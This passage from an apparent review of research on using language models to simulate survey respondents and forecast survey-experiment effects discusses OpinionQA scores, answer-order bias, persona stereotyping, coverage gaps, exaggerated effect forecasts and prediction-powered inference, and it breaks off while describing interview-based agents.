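W is the distance and N is the number of options. The score is averaged over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match. A model can score around 0.8 with little information about public opinion. If people's answers split 40/30/20/10% and the model gives each option 25%, W is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. Ada, a small OpenAI model, scored higher than the much larger davinci for every political and income group, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of how much a model has learned about the public.

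Each of the 60 groups of people gave answers closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Most models' answers resembled the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change resemble each other.

The next table shows scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
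|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Among these groups, davinci was closest to people on low incomes and text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. The later model's answers were further than davinci's from those of every group in the table, but the distance grew least for liberals. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people.

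The drop happened mainly because text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% probability to a single option. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Democrats would do. On contentious subjects, its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, but left out the people in those groups who disagree. On religion, though, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

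All nine models represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the crowdworkers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were 65 or older. The raters' ages can't fully explain the problem, because the base models were trained without such ratings and had the same weakness.

Telling the models which group to imitate helped only a little, even though the researchers tried three kinds of prompt on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, kept whichever best matched the group's real answers. The models usually improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst still lagged behind.

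### Models that prefer the letter A

*Whose Opinions* assumes that the probability a model gives to an answer letter reflects an opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* challenges this assumption by testing 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. All 43 models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a population made up mostly of women.

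To remove this bias, they shuffled the answers many times and averaged the results. They then measured how evenly each model's probabilities were spread, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and k is the number of options. An even split between two options gives 1, and a split of 95% to 5% gives about 0.29. Real answers varied widely in this respect. Americans divide almost equally by sex, for example, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. After shuffling, the base models gave nearly even splits on every question. GPT-4 was the closest to the human data, yet its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

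This casts doubt on the rankings of groups in OpinionQA. A model that splits its answers evenly will look more like a group that divides 55 to 45 than one that divides 80 to 20, whatever the two groups believe. Base models seemed to represent moderates and people on low incomes best, and these groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories in the Pew surveys. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and got similar results, but that doesn't answer this objection, because the pattern remains after shuffling.

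The objection is weaker against the shift towards liberals. In a separate test that asked for ratings from 0 to 100, with no answer letters, ChatGPT's portrayal of an average citizen was closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The census test is also weak evidence about silicon sampling, because its main experiments used no personas. There is no particular reason to expect a model with no assigned identity to answer "male" or "female".

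### Close averages, wrong relationships

The test with ratings comes from *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), which mainly studied personas. The test used "feeling thermometers", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For each of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 Turbo a persona with the person's age, race, income, party and other details, and collected about 30 sets of ratings.

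The average ratings were close to the human ones, but they varied too little. This makes a survey's results look more certain than they are, because the standard error of an average is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. If real ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and simulated ones only 10, the error calculated from 400 simulated respondents will be 0.5 points instead of 1. Someone who planned a real survey with these figures would think that 100 people were enough when the study needed 400. Simulating more respondents makes the calculated error smaller still, without adding any information about real people.

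Bisbee and colleagues also used regression to estimate how ratings differ by one trait, such as education, among people who are otherwise alike. In the simulated data, 48% of these estimates, called coefficients, differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So in about 15% of all cases, a researcher using the simulated data would have concluded that a trait makes people warmer towards a group when it makes them colder, or the reverse.

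The same prompt also gave a different distribution of ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI updated the model. The older version became unavailable that September, so nobody can repeat the original test exactly. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving a copy of an open model, but they can't save a copy of ChatGPT. Small changes in the prompt affected the results as well, which lets researchers keep adjusting the wording until they get the answers they expect.

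These findings don't directly contradict those of Argyle and colleagues, who used an older model and read votes from its word probabilities. Bisbee and colleagues had a chatbot write down ratings of social groups, a harder task with many more possible answers. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, may explain part of the difference. In the Pew tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models were worse than base models at answering as individual respondents.

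### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways personas can misrepresent social groups. A model may misportray a group by answering as outsiders imagine its members would, and it may also flatten the group by ignoring differences among its members. Misportrayal could come from the training text, because people often name a group when they write about others but seldom state their own race or gender before giving an opinion. A model told to answer "as a Black woman" may therefore draw on what other people have written about Black women.

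*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, to simulate 9,249 participants in a 2012 American arts survey. For each participant, the models chose which of 17 musical genres, from opera to hip-hop, that person would like. They chose too many genres and badly distorted the links between tastes for different genres. They also exaggerated differences by race and gender and reproduced outdated associations between taste and social class. What became popular after 2012 may also have influenced their answers, although the prompt included the year.

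Ma and colleagues also tested the common explanation that models do worse with people who are less Western, educated or wealthy because less of the training text is about them. This did not explain the errors in predicting individuals' tastes well. More text about a neglected group may therefore help less than people expect, especially if outsiders write most of it.

Political polls give clearer figures on how errors differ between groups. Verasight (2025), a company that sells surveys of real people, gave several models the traits of individual respondents and asked how each person would answer. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results. On approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress, the models missed the overall percentages by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points,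 but it reached 15 for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders. The figure for Pacific Islanders is unreliable because a national sample contains few of them, so the human percentage could be well off too. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did.

Verasight has a commercial reason to publicise such failures, but academic work supports the finding about groups. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey. Accuracy varied widely between models, results for subgroups were weak, and small changes in the prompt had severe effects. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* found that simulation failed on non-political subjects as well as political ones, using questions that researchers from across the polling industry submitted for 2,000 American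 adults and a matching simulated sample.

### Simulated people who resemble nobody

All these tests compare answers to single questions, or relationships between a few questions. Kumagae and Kaneko instead measured how far real respondents were from their nearest simulated match. They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 ANES, and defined the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers.

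Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is calculated within a group of people who share certain traits, such as women in their thirties:

1. Find each real person's distance to the nearest simulated person.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only 5% of them exceed.
3. Do the same with each real person's distance to the nearest other real person.
4. Divide the first percentile by the second.

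If 95% of people have another real person within a distance of 0.20 and a simulated one within 0.25, the gap is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the group as well as a second sample of real people would. Because the measure uses the 95th percentile, it depends mainly on the people who are hardest to match.

The researchers tested six models on hundreds of such groups, each with 100 simulated people. The table also shows the results after the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match the real percentages on every question.

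| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Corrected | ANES | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
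| Independent answers | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |
| Second human sample | 1.001 | – | 1.000 | – |

The "independent answers" come from a program that picks each answer at random according to the real percentages. If 60% of a group believe in God and 30% support a tax rise, each simulated person has a 60% chance of believing in God and a separate 30% chance of supporting the tax rise, regardless of any connection between the two views. These simulated people can hold combinations of views that hardly anyone holds, but they covered the real population better than the people simulated by any of the six models.

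Much of the reason is that the models got the percentages wrong. With the percentages corrected, every model did better than independent answers. So the models had learned something about which opinions go together, but their errors on single questions outweighed it.

The models also failed in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the measure and calculated how far each simulated person was from the nearest real one. For Llama on the World Values Survey, this ratio was only 0.722 because its simulated people stayed close to typical respondents, which left unusual respondents without a near match. Kumagae and Kaneko connect this to the flattening that Wang and colleagues describe. Qwen had the opposite problem on the ANES, with a ratio of 1.213. Its simulated people gave sets of answers unlike those of any real respondent, which is closer to misportrayal.

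A Gaussian copula preserves the percentage of people giving each answer and reproduces how the answers to each pair of questions are related. For each simulated person, it draws one random number per question from a bell curve, correlating the numbers so that questions with related answers in the real data tend to get similar numbers. It then turns each number into an answer in a way that preserves the real percentages. If two questions each get 50% "yes", independent draws give 25% of people "yes" to both, 25% "no" to both and 50% one of each. With a correlation of 0.8 between the random numbers, about 40% say "yes" to both, 40% say "no" to both and 20% give one of each.

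The comparison favours the copula, because it is fitted to answers from the same people it has to match, while the language models are given only a few of those people's traits. Someone who wants to replace a survey doesn't have those answers, so Kumagae and Kaneko present the copula as a reference point, not a rival product. But the copula is a simple model that uses only the relationships between pairs of questions, and no version of any language model they tested did better, even after the correction supplied the real percentages.

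Simulating more people with language models helped surprisingly little. Any method will find closer matches if it produces enough people, and 10,000 independent draws per group reduced the gap on a subset of the World Values Survey to 1.003. Three open models still had gaps between 1.094 and 1.130 with the same number of simulated people. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000 people per group to reach 1.

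Common checks can miss the problem entirely. One published score compares the correlations between questions across demographic groups. In the World Values Survey, independent answers score 0.994 on it, and two halves of the real sample score 0.995. The score uses group averages, so shuffling answers among the members of each group doesn't change it, even though shuffling destroys the connection between a person's religion and their politics.

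### Narrower claims, better prompts and survey training

Defenders of silicon sampling can reply that Argyle and colleagues never promised a perfect copy of the population. They claimed only that GPT-3 had algorithmic fidelity in American politics, and told researchers to test each new subject separately. This reply answers the results on music, but it is weaker against those of Bisbee and colleagues, who also used the ANES, and against the coverage gap in the 2024 ANES. The errors matter even if researchers use the simulation only for planning, since a pilot study that gets the sign of a relationship wrong may lead them to test the wrong hypothesis. Most of the same team now put more weight on validation. In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are most useful when researchers keep to the scientific goal of drawing conclusions about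 real people.

Better prompts reduce the errors. In the main coverage test, the prompt for each question showed up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko included all the earlier answers, the gap shrank for all six models on both surveys, and Gemma on the World Values Survey and Llama on the ANES did significantly better than independent answers. This takes more computing but no extra human data, so there is good reason to do it when simulating a long questionnaire.

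Stronger models also helped, though not always. GPT-5.4, the full-size relative of the nano model, had a smaller gap on both surveys, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only on the ANES. Both beat independent answers on the ANES by less than 0.02 but remained behind the copula. They also moved towards flattening, as their simulated people stayed closer to typical respondents. Lam and colleagues found a related problem when they used GPT-5.4 to simulate Singaporeans. They mapped which answers tend to come from the same people, and the map for simulated people bore little resemblance to the map for real ones.

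Some researchers give the model a long life story instead of a few demographic facts, an approach Kumagae and Kaneko did not test. The added detail might reduce stereotyping, because the model has less to guess from race or gender. Researchers have also built personas from interviews with real people, but silicon sampling is attractive partly because it needs no new participants.

A more direct remedy is to fine-tune a model on real survey answers. Suh and colleagues (2025) created SubPOP, a data set that pairs survey questions with the answers of demographic groups, so that a model can learn how opinions vary within each group. Cao and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach for populations around the world. This training targets the models' wrong percentages on single questions, a weakness found in the coverage test.

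The correction in that test suggests how much such training could achieve. It made the percentages on every question match the real ones, which is the best possible result of fine-tuning for percentages, but the gaps on the World Values Survey were still at least 1.126, compared with 1.041 for the copula. To do better, fine-tuning would also have to teach the models which answers belong to the same person. Training on complete questionnaires might do this, but a table of group percentages doesn't contain that information.

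Fine-tuned language models have one advantage over the copula. They can use what they learned from other questions to predict answers to a new one, whereas the copula needs people's answers to that question first. Researchers can test this ability by leaving whole topics out of the training data, which Tan and colleagues did not do in their Singapore study.

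## Forecasts of survey experiments

Most of the tests on American respondents compared simulated answers with real ones. Social scientists often care more about what changes people's answers, which they study with survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, such as two messages about vaccination, and then ask everyone the same questions to measure the treatment effect.

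In July 2026, *Nature* published a test of whether GPT-4 can forecast these effects. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked, so these effects are a better test of forecasting than a collection of striking published findings.

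### How GPT-4 makes a forecast

According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026), a German newspaper report on the study, GPT-4 received each experiment's design, the answer scales and profiles of fictional participants. The profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give GPT-4 a profile and the text that participants in one condition of the experiment read.
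2. Ask how that person would answer the experiment's questions.
3. Repeat this for a representative set of profiles and for every condition.
4. Average the simulated answers in each condition and subtract one average from the other.

If simulated support for a policy averages 4.6 on a seven-point scale after a message and 4.2 without it, the forecast effect is 0.4 points. The researchers calculate the effect from these two averages rather than asking GPT-4 to predict how well the message will work.

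### Agreement with the real effects

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and real effects in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). That version's collection of 476 effects and 105,165 participants differed slightly from the final one. The *Nature* article also reports a strong correlation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali used the article's published data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) to calculate a correlation of 0.81 for 156 comparisons about which the original experimenters had stated a hypothesis. These came from 51 of the 70 experiments.

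Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that nobody had published or posted online before that data ended. The correlation was still high, at 0.90 in the 2024 version. GPT-4 can't have memorised these results, although it may have learned from earlier experiments on similar questions, which is a legitimate basis for a forecast and one that human experts also use. The unpublished studies were a different set of experiments, and a correlation tends to be higher where the real effects vary more, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 forecasts unseen studies better than familiar ones.

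The researchers also had people forecast the results and pooled their guesses. Pooling is a demanding comparison, since the errors of individual forecasters partly cancel out. The 2024 version described GPT-4 as equal to or better than human forecasters, while the *Nature* article describes its accuracy as similar to that of the pooled forecasts. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that a combination of human and model forecasts was more accurate than either alone. This is what one would expect if people and GPT-4 make partly different mistakes. If two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts have errors with a correlation of c, the error variance of their average is

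(1 + c) / 2

times that of either one. With c = 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the error variance.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an independent test, which used a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive one another. The correlation between forecast and real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. For GPT-3.5 it was only 0.07, even though that model's ratings of moral scenarios had correlated at 0.95 with people's. A model that can predict how people judge an act on average evidently can't always predict what changes their answers.

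GPT-4's forecasts in the *Nature* study were broadly accurate across demographic groups, but Bickley reports that in some comparisons they were more accurate for white and Republican samples. Sample size may explain part of the advantage for white participants. They are the majority in a representative American sample, so the experiments measure effects on them more precisely, and forecasts correlate better with more precise measurements. This explanation works less well for Republicans, who are about as numerous as Democrats. The result also differs from the usual finding that post-trained models' own answers are closest to those of liberals. However, a model can answer like one group and still be better at forecasting how another group will react to a message.

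### Right order, wrong sizes

GPT-4's forecast effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and taz reports that human forecasters exaggerated too. The correlation doesn't reveal this, but a measure called skill does, by comparing the forecasts with a prediction of no effect in every experiment:

skill = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − bᵢ)² / Σbᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for effect i and bᵢ is the real effect. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. If every forecast is double the real effect, each error is as large as the effect, just as it would be if every forecast were zero. The skill is then 0, although the correlation is 1.

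Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's skill on the 156 comparisons was only 0.10. When they rescaled its forecasts for each experiment, using a correction estimated from the other experiments, its skill rose to 0.66. Much of GPT-4's error was therefore in the size of the effects it predicted, and researchers could remove that error with one number learned from past studies.

GPT-4 may exaggerate effects because it processes every word of a message, whereas some participants skim it or click past it. If half the participants ignore the text, the average effect is halved, but the most persuasive message may still rank first. If human forecasters make the same mistake, inattention can't be the whole explanation unless they also fail to account for it. Another possible reason is that people and language models both learned about psychology mainly from experiments with memorable results.

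Ashokkumar and colleagues examined how researchers might use the forecasts to choose interventions, run pilot tests and find published effects that need to be replicated. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about probable uses and risks, and warn that the forecasts could help someone with harmful aims choose among persuasive messages. The forecasts' exaggeration of effect sizes is a particular problem for planning experiments, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size. A researcher who relies on a forecast that is twice the true effect will recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed.

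A correction that suits GPT-4 may make another model's forecasts less accurate. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026, simulate two published experiments on climate change. In one, participants learned that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. In the other, participants in 11 countries were given a similar national figure. The human average moved by 0.351 standard deviations on an index of what people believe others think, and Claude's moved by only 0.065, so halving Claude's forecast would have increased the error. The planned tests found no sign that Claude exaggerated the effect on what participants intended to do. These are only two experiments on one subject, and Shao and colleagues decided to emphasise the result on beliefs after seeing it, but the findings are still a reason to estimate a new correction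 for each model.

### A forecast of no effect

Researchers sometimes validate a simulation by checking whether its effect is equivalent to the human one. They choose a margin δ, the largest error they would accept, and the simulation passes if

|E| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where E is the simulated effect minus the human effect and SE is the standard error of that difference. The second term allows for chance, so a small error is not enough if the estimate is imprecise.

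Shao and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero often passes too. Suppose a message changes people's answers by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and the margin is 0.20. The forecast of zero is wrong by 0.05, and 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05 is 0.132, which is within the margin. A simulation that passes may therefore have predicted people's reactions, or the message may not have changed its answers at all. Researchers can check whether a forecast of zero would pass from the human results, before they run any simulation.

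The table compares GPT-4's uncorrected forecasts with a forecast of zero on the 156 comparisons, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations.

| Test | GPT-4 | Forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the human effect | 58 | 72 |
| Right about whether the effect was statistically significant | 91 or 110 | 93 |

GPT-4 has two results in the second row because Shao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of its forecasts in two ways. On the first test it did worse than a forecast that uses no information about the experiment. It also passed slightly fewer times than the 61.4 they would expect from a simulation that ignores every message but has the same random noise as GPT-4.

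GPT-4 passed 16 of the 84 comparisons on which a forecast of zero fails, whereas the simulation that ignores messages would have passed about 1.6. So GPT-4 did respond to the content of the experiments, as the correlation suggests, but its other 42 passes provide little evidence of this. Rescaling also raised the total number of passes from 58 to 76, including 22 on which a forecast of zero failed.

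Shao and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the results of their Claude test, and they based the margin on a conventional definition of a small effect. But their main recommendation doesn't depend on that margin, since anyone who reports equivalence can also report how a forecast of zero would do. They also show that small experiments can't provide a strict test. With two equal groups, even a perfect simulation can pass at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations only if the human experiment has more than about 136 people per group. At a margin of 0.10, the threshold is about 540.

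### Differences between experiments

A correlation across many experiments mixes the ability to predict which subjects or questions are easier to influence with the ability to predict which of several messages will work best in a given experiment. The invented example below, with effects in percentage points, shows how much a forecaster's skill at the two can differ.

| Experiment | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
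|---|---|---|---|
| A, real effect | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| A, forecast | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| B, real effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B, forecast | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation over all six effects is 0.92, but within each experiment it is −1 because the forecasts rank the messages in reverse order. The forecasts would help someone decide whether to run experiment A or B, but picking a message at random would be better than using them to choose one.

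Megastudies, which compare many interventions on the same outcome, are a harder test of whether a model can rank interventions, because knowing that one subject is easier to influence than another doesn't help. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 megastudies with 606 effects, and GPT-4's correlations were lower than on the 70 survey experiments. According to taz, its forecasts were considerably less accurate. They were still comparable to the pooled forecasts of experts, so experts also had difficulty predicting these effects.

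The drop is consistent with the idea that differences between experiments raised the original correlation, but it doesn't prove it. taz describes the large studies as including field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings, and such behaviour may be harder to predict than answers to a questionnaire. Chance also matters more when the interventions have similar effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and the measurements have a standard error of s, even someone who knew every true effect would be expected to reach a correlation of only about

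√(τ² / (τ² + s²))

When τ and s are both one percentage point, this ceiling is 0.71. A low correlation in a megastudy can therefore come partly from the human data.

Lippert and colleagues found evidence to the contrary, with GPT-4's forecasts reaching a correlation of 0.89 within a single large study. But that study measured several kinds of perception, some of which may have been much easier to influence than others. Someone choosing between messages would learn most from the correlation between forecast and real effects for a single outcome in a single experiment, adjusted for measurement precision.

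### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Someone who replaces an experiment with a simulation has no measured effect to check the simulation against. A common alternative is to check whether the simulated answers look realistic, for instance whether they have the right averages. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models with more realistic answers also estimate effects more accurately.

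Models that predict survey answers more accurately might not predict the effects of messages more accurately, because an effect is the difference between answers with and without the message. If a model's answers are 20 points too high in both cases, the errors cancel out and the predicted effect is right. Another model's answers might be 3 points too high with the message and 3 points too low without it. These answers are much closer to people's real ones, but the predicted effect is off by 6 points, which is larger than the effect of many real messages.

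Li and Ji tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on data from an international climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment tried 11 interventions, including a text about the scientific consensus, and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. For each participant, the models predicted the answers of someone with the same profile. Li and Ji compared the models' predictions with those of two types of regression that they had fitted to human answers. The table shows the average errors on a scale from 0 to 100.

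| Method | Error on individual answers | Error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on effects were about twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human data. The table still shows that checking only the predicted answers would have missed a large difference in how accurately the effects were predicted.

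Li and Ji chose between prompts as a researcher without experimental results would have to, by checking how well the models predicted participants who had received no intervention. The best prompt on this test included answers from similar people. It reduced the error on individual answers to between 22.8 and 25.0 points, but it increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, the error on effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt asked the models to reason through a psychological theory of how values and beliefs lead to action. It reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, to 5.4 to 5.8 points overall. Its results on individual answers were mixed, so researchers who judged prompts only by individual answers would probably have rejected it.

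Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries ranked in the top ten for both realistic answers and accurate effects. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, which covered 12 and 27 countries.

The models did worst at predicting environmental action. In the human data, belief in climate change and environmental action had a correlation of only 0.11, because many people who worry about the climate do little about it. In GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39. The prompt based on psychological theory gave the best estimates of effects, but it raised the correlation to 0.75.

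Li and Ji also edited three of the interventions. When they reversed the argument of the text on scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by 4.49 points, so the model was responding to the text's content. Its predictions for action rose or fell regardless of the argument. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes made its estimate more accurate for one intervention and much less accurate for another.

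All three models were inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models might have smaller errors. The finding doesn't contradict the *Nature* study, which mainly measured whether forecasts rank effects correctly. A model that exaggerates every effect can have a large average error and still rank the effects correctly. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.10 is not quite zero. But the correlation is far too weak to justify trusting a simulated effect just because the answers look lifelike.

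### Training on past experiments

Data from past experiments can also be used to train models. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a data set called SocSci210 from 210 experiments with publicly available data. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants. They fine-tuned several models on it and named them Socrates.

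The strongest, Socrates-Qwen-14B, is based on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Kolluri and colleagues report that, on experiments left out of its training data, its predictions were 36% better aligned with the distributions of human answers than the predictions of the same Qwen model before fine-tuning. Leaving out whole experiments makes this a better test than the one in Singapore, where the training and test sets shared all their questions.

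The 36% is a relative improvement, so it doesn't show how close the predictions were to people's answers. A model's distance from the human distribution falls by 36% whether it goes from 0.50 to 0.32 or from 0.25 to 0.16. The figure also measures how realistic the answers are. Given what Li and Ji found, it is weak evidence that Socrates forecasts treatment effects better, even though its training data came from experiments. To show that, researchers would need to compare how accurately the model forecasts effects before and after fine-tuning, and include a forecast of zero effect as a baseline.

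Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich, worries in comments quoted by taz that relying on simulations could, in the longer term, lead to synthetic data producing results that then help to generate more synthetic data. SocSci210 avoids this because it consists of human answers. If future archives contained unlabelled simulated experiments, a model trained on them could learn earlier models' exaggerated effects as if people had produced them.

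### Correcting predictions with human answers

Researchers can use a model's predictions without assuming they are accurate if they also collect some human answers. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this called prediction-powered inference. A study that combines human participants with predictions in this way has a mixed-subjects design.

The model first predicts the answers of a large number of people. The researchers then question a smaller random sample from the same population, for whom they also have predictions, and use the average error in that sample to correct the overall prediction:

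estimate = mean prediction + mean of (human answer − prediction) in the checked sample

Suppose the model predicts that 62% of the population support a policy. In the checked sample, the model predicted 60% support, but the actual figure was 50%. It overestimated support by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

The estimate differs from the human sample's 50% because the method uses the model's predictions to adjust for who happened to be in the sample. The model predicted slightly less support among these people than in the whole population (60% against 62%). If it is right about that difference, the sample included slightly too many opponents by chance.

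In an experiment, researchers can correct the estimate for each condition and then subtract one from the other to get the effect. If the model forecasts an effect of 8 points, and it also forecast 8 in the checked sample when the human effect was 4, the corrected estimate is 4. Researchers can therefore remove GPT-4's exaggeration without knowing its cause.

It does not assume that the model is accurate or unbiased, but it does need several other things to be true:

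- The checked people are a random sample of the population for which the model made predictions, or the researchers know each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.
- The researchers produce all the predictions in the same way, with the same model version and prompt.
- The model has not learned from the answers in the checked sample, which would make its errors there look too small.
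- The human sample is large enough for the usual calculations of uncertainty.

Researchers using silicon samples can easily break the first condition. If the personas describe the whole country but the human participants are mostly young, the gap between 60% and 62% may reflect age instead of chance, and the estimate will be wrong. A correction for the whole population also doesn't make the predictions accurate for each group within it. Researchers who want to report results for Black respondents, for example, need enough Black respondents in the checked sample.

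How much human data the method saves depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

where f is a prediction, Y is a human answer, N is the number of people with predictions only and n is the number in the checked sample. Predictions are cheap, so N can be very large and the first term almost disappears. The second term then has to be smaller than Var(Y)/n, the variance from using the human answers alone. If the predictions vary as much as real answers do, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. With a weaker correlation, the basic method is less precise than ignoring the model.

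A refined version avoids this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (mean prediction for everyone − mean prediction in the checked sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, so the example again comes to 50 + (62 − 60) = 52%, while setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's predictions. With the best λ and an almost unlimited number of predictions, researchers need 1 − r² times as many human participants to reach the same precision as without the model, where r is the correlation between individuals' predicted and real answers.

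| Correlation for individuals | Human participants still needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 81% |

The 0.85 from the 2024 version of the *Nature* study measures how well GPT-4 ranked the average effects of different treatments, not how well it predicted individual participants' answers, so it can't be put into this formula to get a saving of 72%. Language models are much weaker at predicting individual answers, as Chen and colleagues found with the General Social Survey. Researchers can already use participants' demographic traits to make an experiment more precise with ordinary regression, so the fair measure of a language model's contribution is how much it saves beyond that.

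Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) also study predictions mainly as an addition to human data, and they consider simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments*, they work out when different versions of the method improve precision. One version chooses a separate weight for each condition of an experiment, and another uses the difference between a person's predicted answers under two conditions. They also provide software that helps researchers choose a version and divide a budget between human participants and predictions. If the predictions barely correlate with people's answers in a small pilot sample, nearly all of the money should go to human participants.

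## Simulations of particular individuals

The better a model predicts individuals, the less human data researchers need to collect, but most of the models tested so far were given only a few facts about each person. To test whether more information helps, researchers at Stanford used long interviews, and researchers at Columbia used hundreds of survey answers per person.

### Two-hour interviews

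Park and colleagues, the Stanford team, recruited 1,052 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. They built a simulated version of each person, which they call a generative agent, and tested it in five steps:

1. The participant talks to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The program reads out questions from an existing script, the American Voices Project, about people's life stories and their views on society. After each reply, a language model decides whether to ask a follow-up question or move on.
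2. The participant answers the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, plays five economic games for real money and takes part in five experiments.
3. Two weeks later, the participant repeats everything except the interview.
4. The researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and tell a language model (originally GPT-4o) to imitate the participant. The model then answers the same questions.
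5. The researchers compare the agent's answers with the participant's, and divide the agent's score by the participant's own consistency.

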